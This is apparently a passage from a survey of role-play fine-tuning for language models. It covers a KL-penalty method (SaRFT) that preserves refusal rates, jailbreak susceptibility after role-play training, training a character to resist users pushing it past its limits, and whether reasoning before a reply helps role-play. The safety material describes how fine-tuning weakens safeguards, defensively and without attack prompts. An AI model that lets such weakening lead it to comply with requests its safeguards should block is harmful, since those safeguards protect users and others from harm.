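$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda L_{\text{KL}}$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ rewards imitating the character's replies. $L_{\text{KL}}$ applies only to the flagged examples and penalises the model for departing from its original predictions, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. SaRFT flagged about 41% of Gaston's examples but only 20% of Hawking's. Gaston's flagged lines tended to be more abrasive and exaggerated than his others, so some of the examples that weaken refusals may also encourage a theatrical style.

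The researchers tested the method on ten characters and three models. The table gives the average refusal rate over three sets of harmful requests.

| Model | Before role-play training | After ordinary SFT | After SaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.1% | 73.0% | 87.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94.3% | 81.3% | 92.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.2% |

SaRFT recovered 56% to 82% of the lost refusals, and role-play scores stayed about the same as with ordinary SFT. Most of the benefit seems to come from penalizing the model for moving away from its original predictions on some of the data, regardless of which examples are used. Applying this penalty to randomly chosen examples brought Llama to 82.9%, and choosing them with SaRFT added about 4 points. With LoRA, SaRFT lost only about 1% of the original safety.

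Another approach left the trained model unchanged and adjusted its word choices as it generated text. This restored Llama's refusal rate to 94.5% but kept less than half of the improvement in role-play.

A model can appear safer because it has forgotten a skill. Ordinary SFT made Llama much easier to manipulate with prompts designed to defeat its safeguards, but made Qwen and Gemma slightly more resistant. The researchers suggest that role-play training had weakened the models' ability to read coded text and computer code, so they no longer understood requests hidden in them. If so, the added resistance would last only until the models regained that ability.

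KuaiRP's refusals improved with role-play training. After SFT, refusals of sensitive political requests rose from 82.0% to 97.7%, and refusals of sexual ones from 95.2% to 97.9%. Resistance to attempts to push the character beyond its limits rose from 42.5% to 73.5%. Kuaishou had told some of its simulated users to make such attempts and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write the character's replies, so the training data included examples of a character resisting them. The two studies used different requests, but together they suggest that whether role-play training weakens or strengthens refusals depends on the content of the training examples.

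### Reasoning before speaking

Some applications have the model reason before the character speaks, as the external-memory system did with M2-her. Feng, Dou and Kong (2025), in *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability*, tested whether this helps. They ran 17 models on six role-play benchmarks, once answering directly and once instructed to reason step by step. Reasoning was more likely to lower scores on four benchmarks and raised them on the other two.

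The researchers then read cases in which reasoning had hurt Qwen 2.5 7B and found two causes. The model had to divide its attention between solving a problem and playing a part, and the formal, orderly style of the reasoning carried over into the character's speech. For example, if Marrow's model begins by listing treatments for pain, his reply may be "Six bells. There are three options to consider."

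However, style can't be the whole explanation, because the model's tone makes no difference to its multiple-choice answers. One of the four benchmarks on which reasoning hurt performance consists of multiple-choice questions about characters' motives, and most of another is also multiple choice.

Models trained to reason, such as o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also played characters poorly. Smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did worse than the models they started from. This may be forgetting in the opposite direction, with reasoning training overwriting role-play ability. These are early reasoning models, and the result may not apply to current ones. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, scored higher on MiniMax's 100-turn benchmark with longer reasoning.

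HER, the model that writes a hidden plan before each reply, did benefit from reasoning. On the CoSER test, which uses scenes from novels, the version trained without the plan averaged 48.64 and the version trained with it averaged 50.92. RL then raised the average to 53.12. The plan improved character fidelity most, by 3.21 points. The gain from the plan is modest, and Du and colleagues give no margin of error for it.

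The two findings are compatible because the models used different kinds of reasoning. Feng and colleagues added a general instruction to models that had mostly learned step-by-step reasoning from other tasks. HER learned from plans that a language model had revised to fit what the character did next in the book, so each example connected the reasoning to a reply in character.

HER also keeps the planner's third-person voice separate from the character's. The software deletes old plans, so their analytical style doesn't build up in the conversation history. The reward model doesn't receive the plans either, so training doesn't reward HER for making Marrow sound analytical.

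Special training may not always be necessary. In the *MemRole* experiments, prompting an ordinary Qwen3-32B to think about the scene and the relevant memories helped it about twice as much as general step-by-step reasoning did. What a model reasons about seems to matter as well as how it was trained. Feng and colleagues recommend developing reasoning specifically for role-play.

A developer who needs a visible analysis before each reply could therefore start with a prompt that asks specifically about the character and the evidence. If the model still drops the tags or starts to sound like a report, it is probably better to train it further on examples that pair the analysis with a reply in character, along with enough general data to preserve its other abilities.
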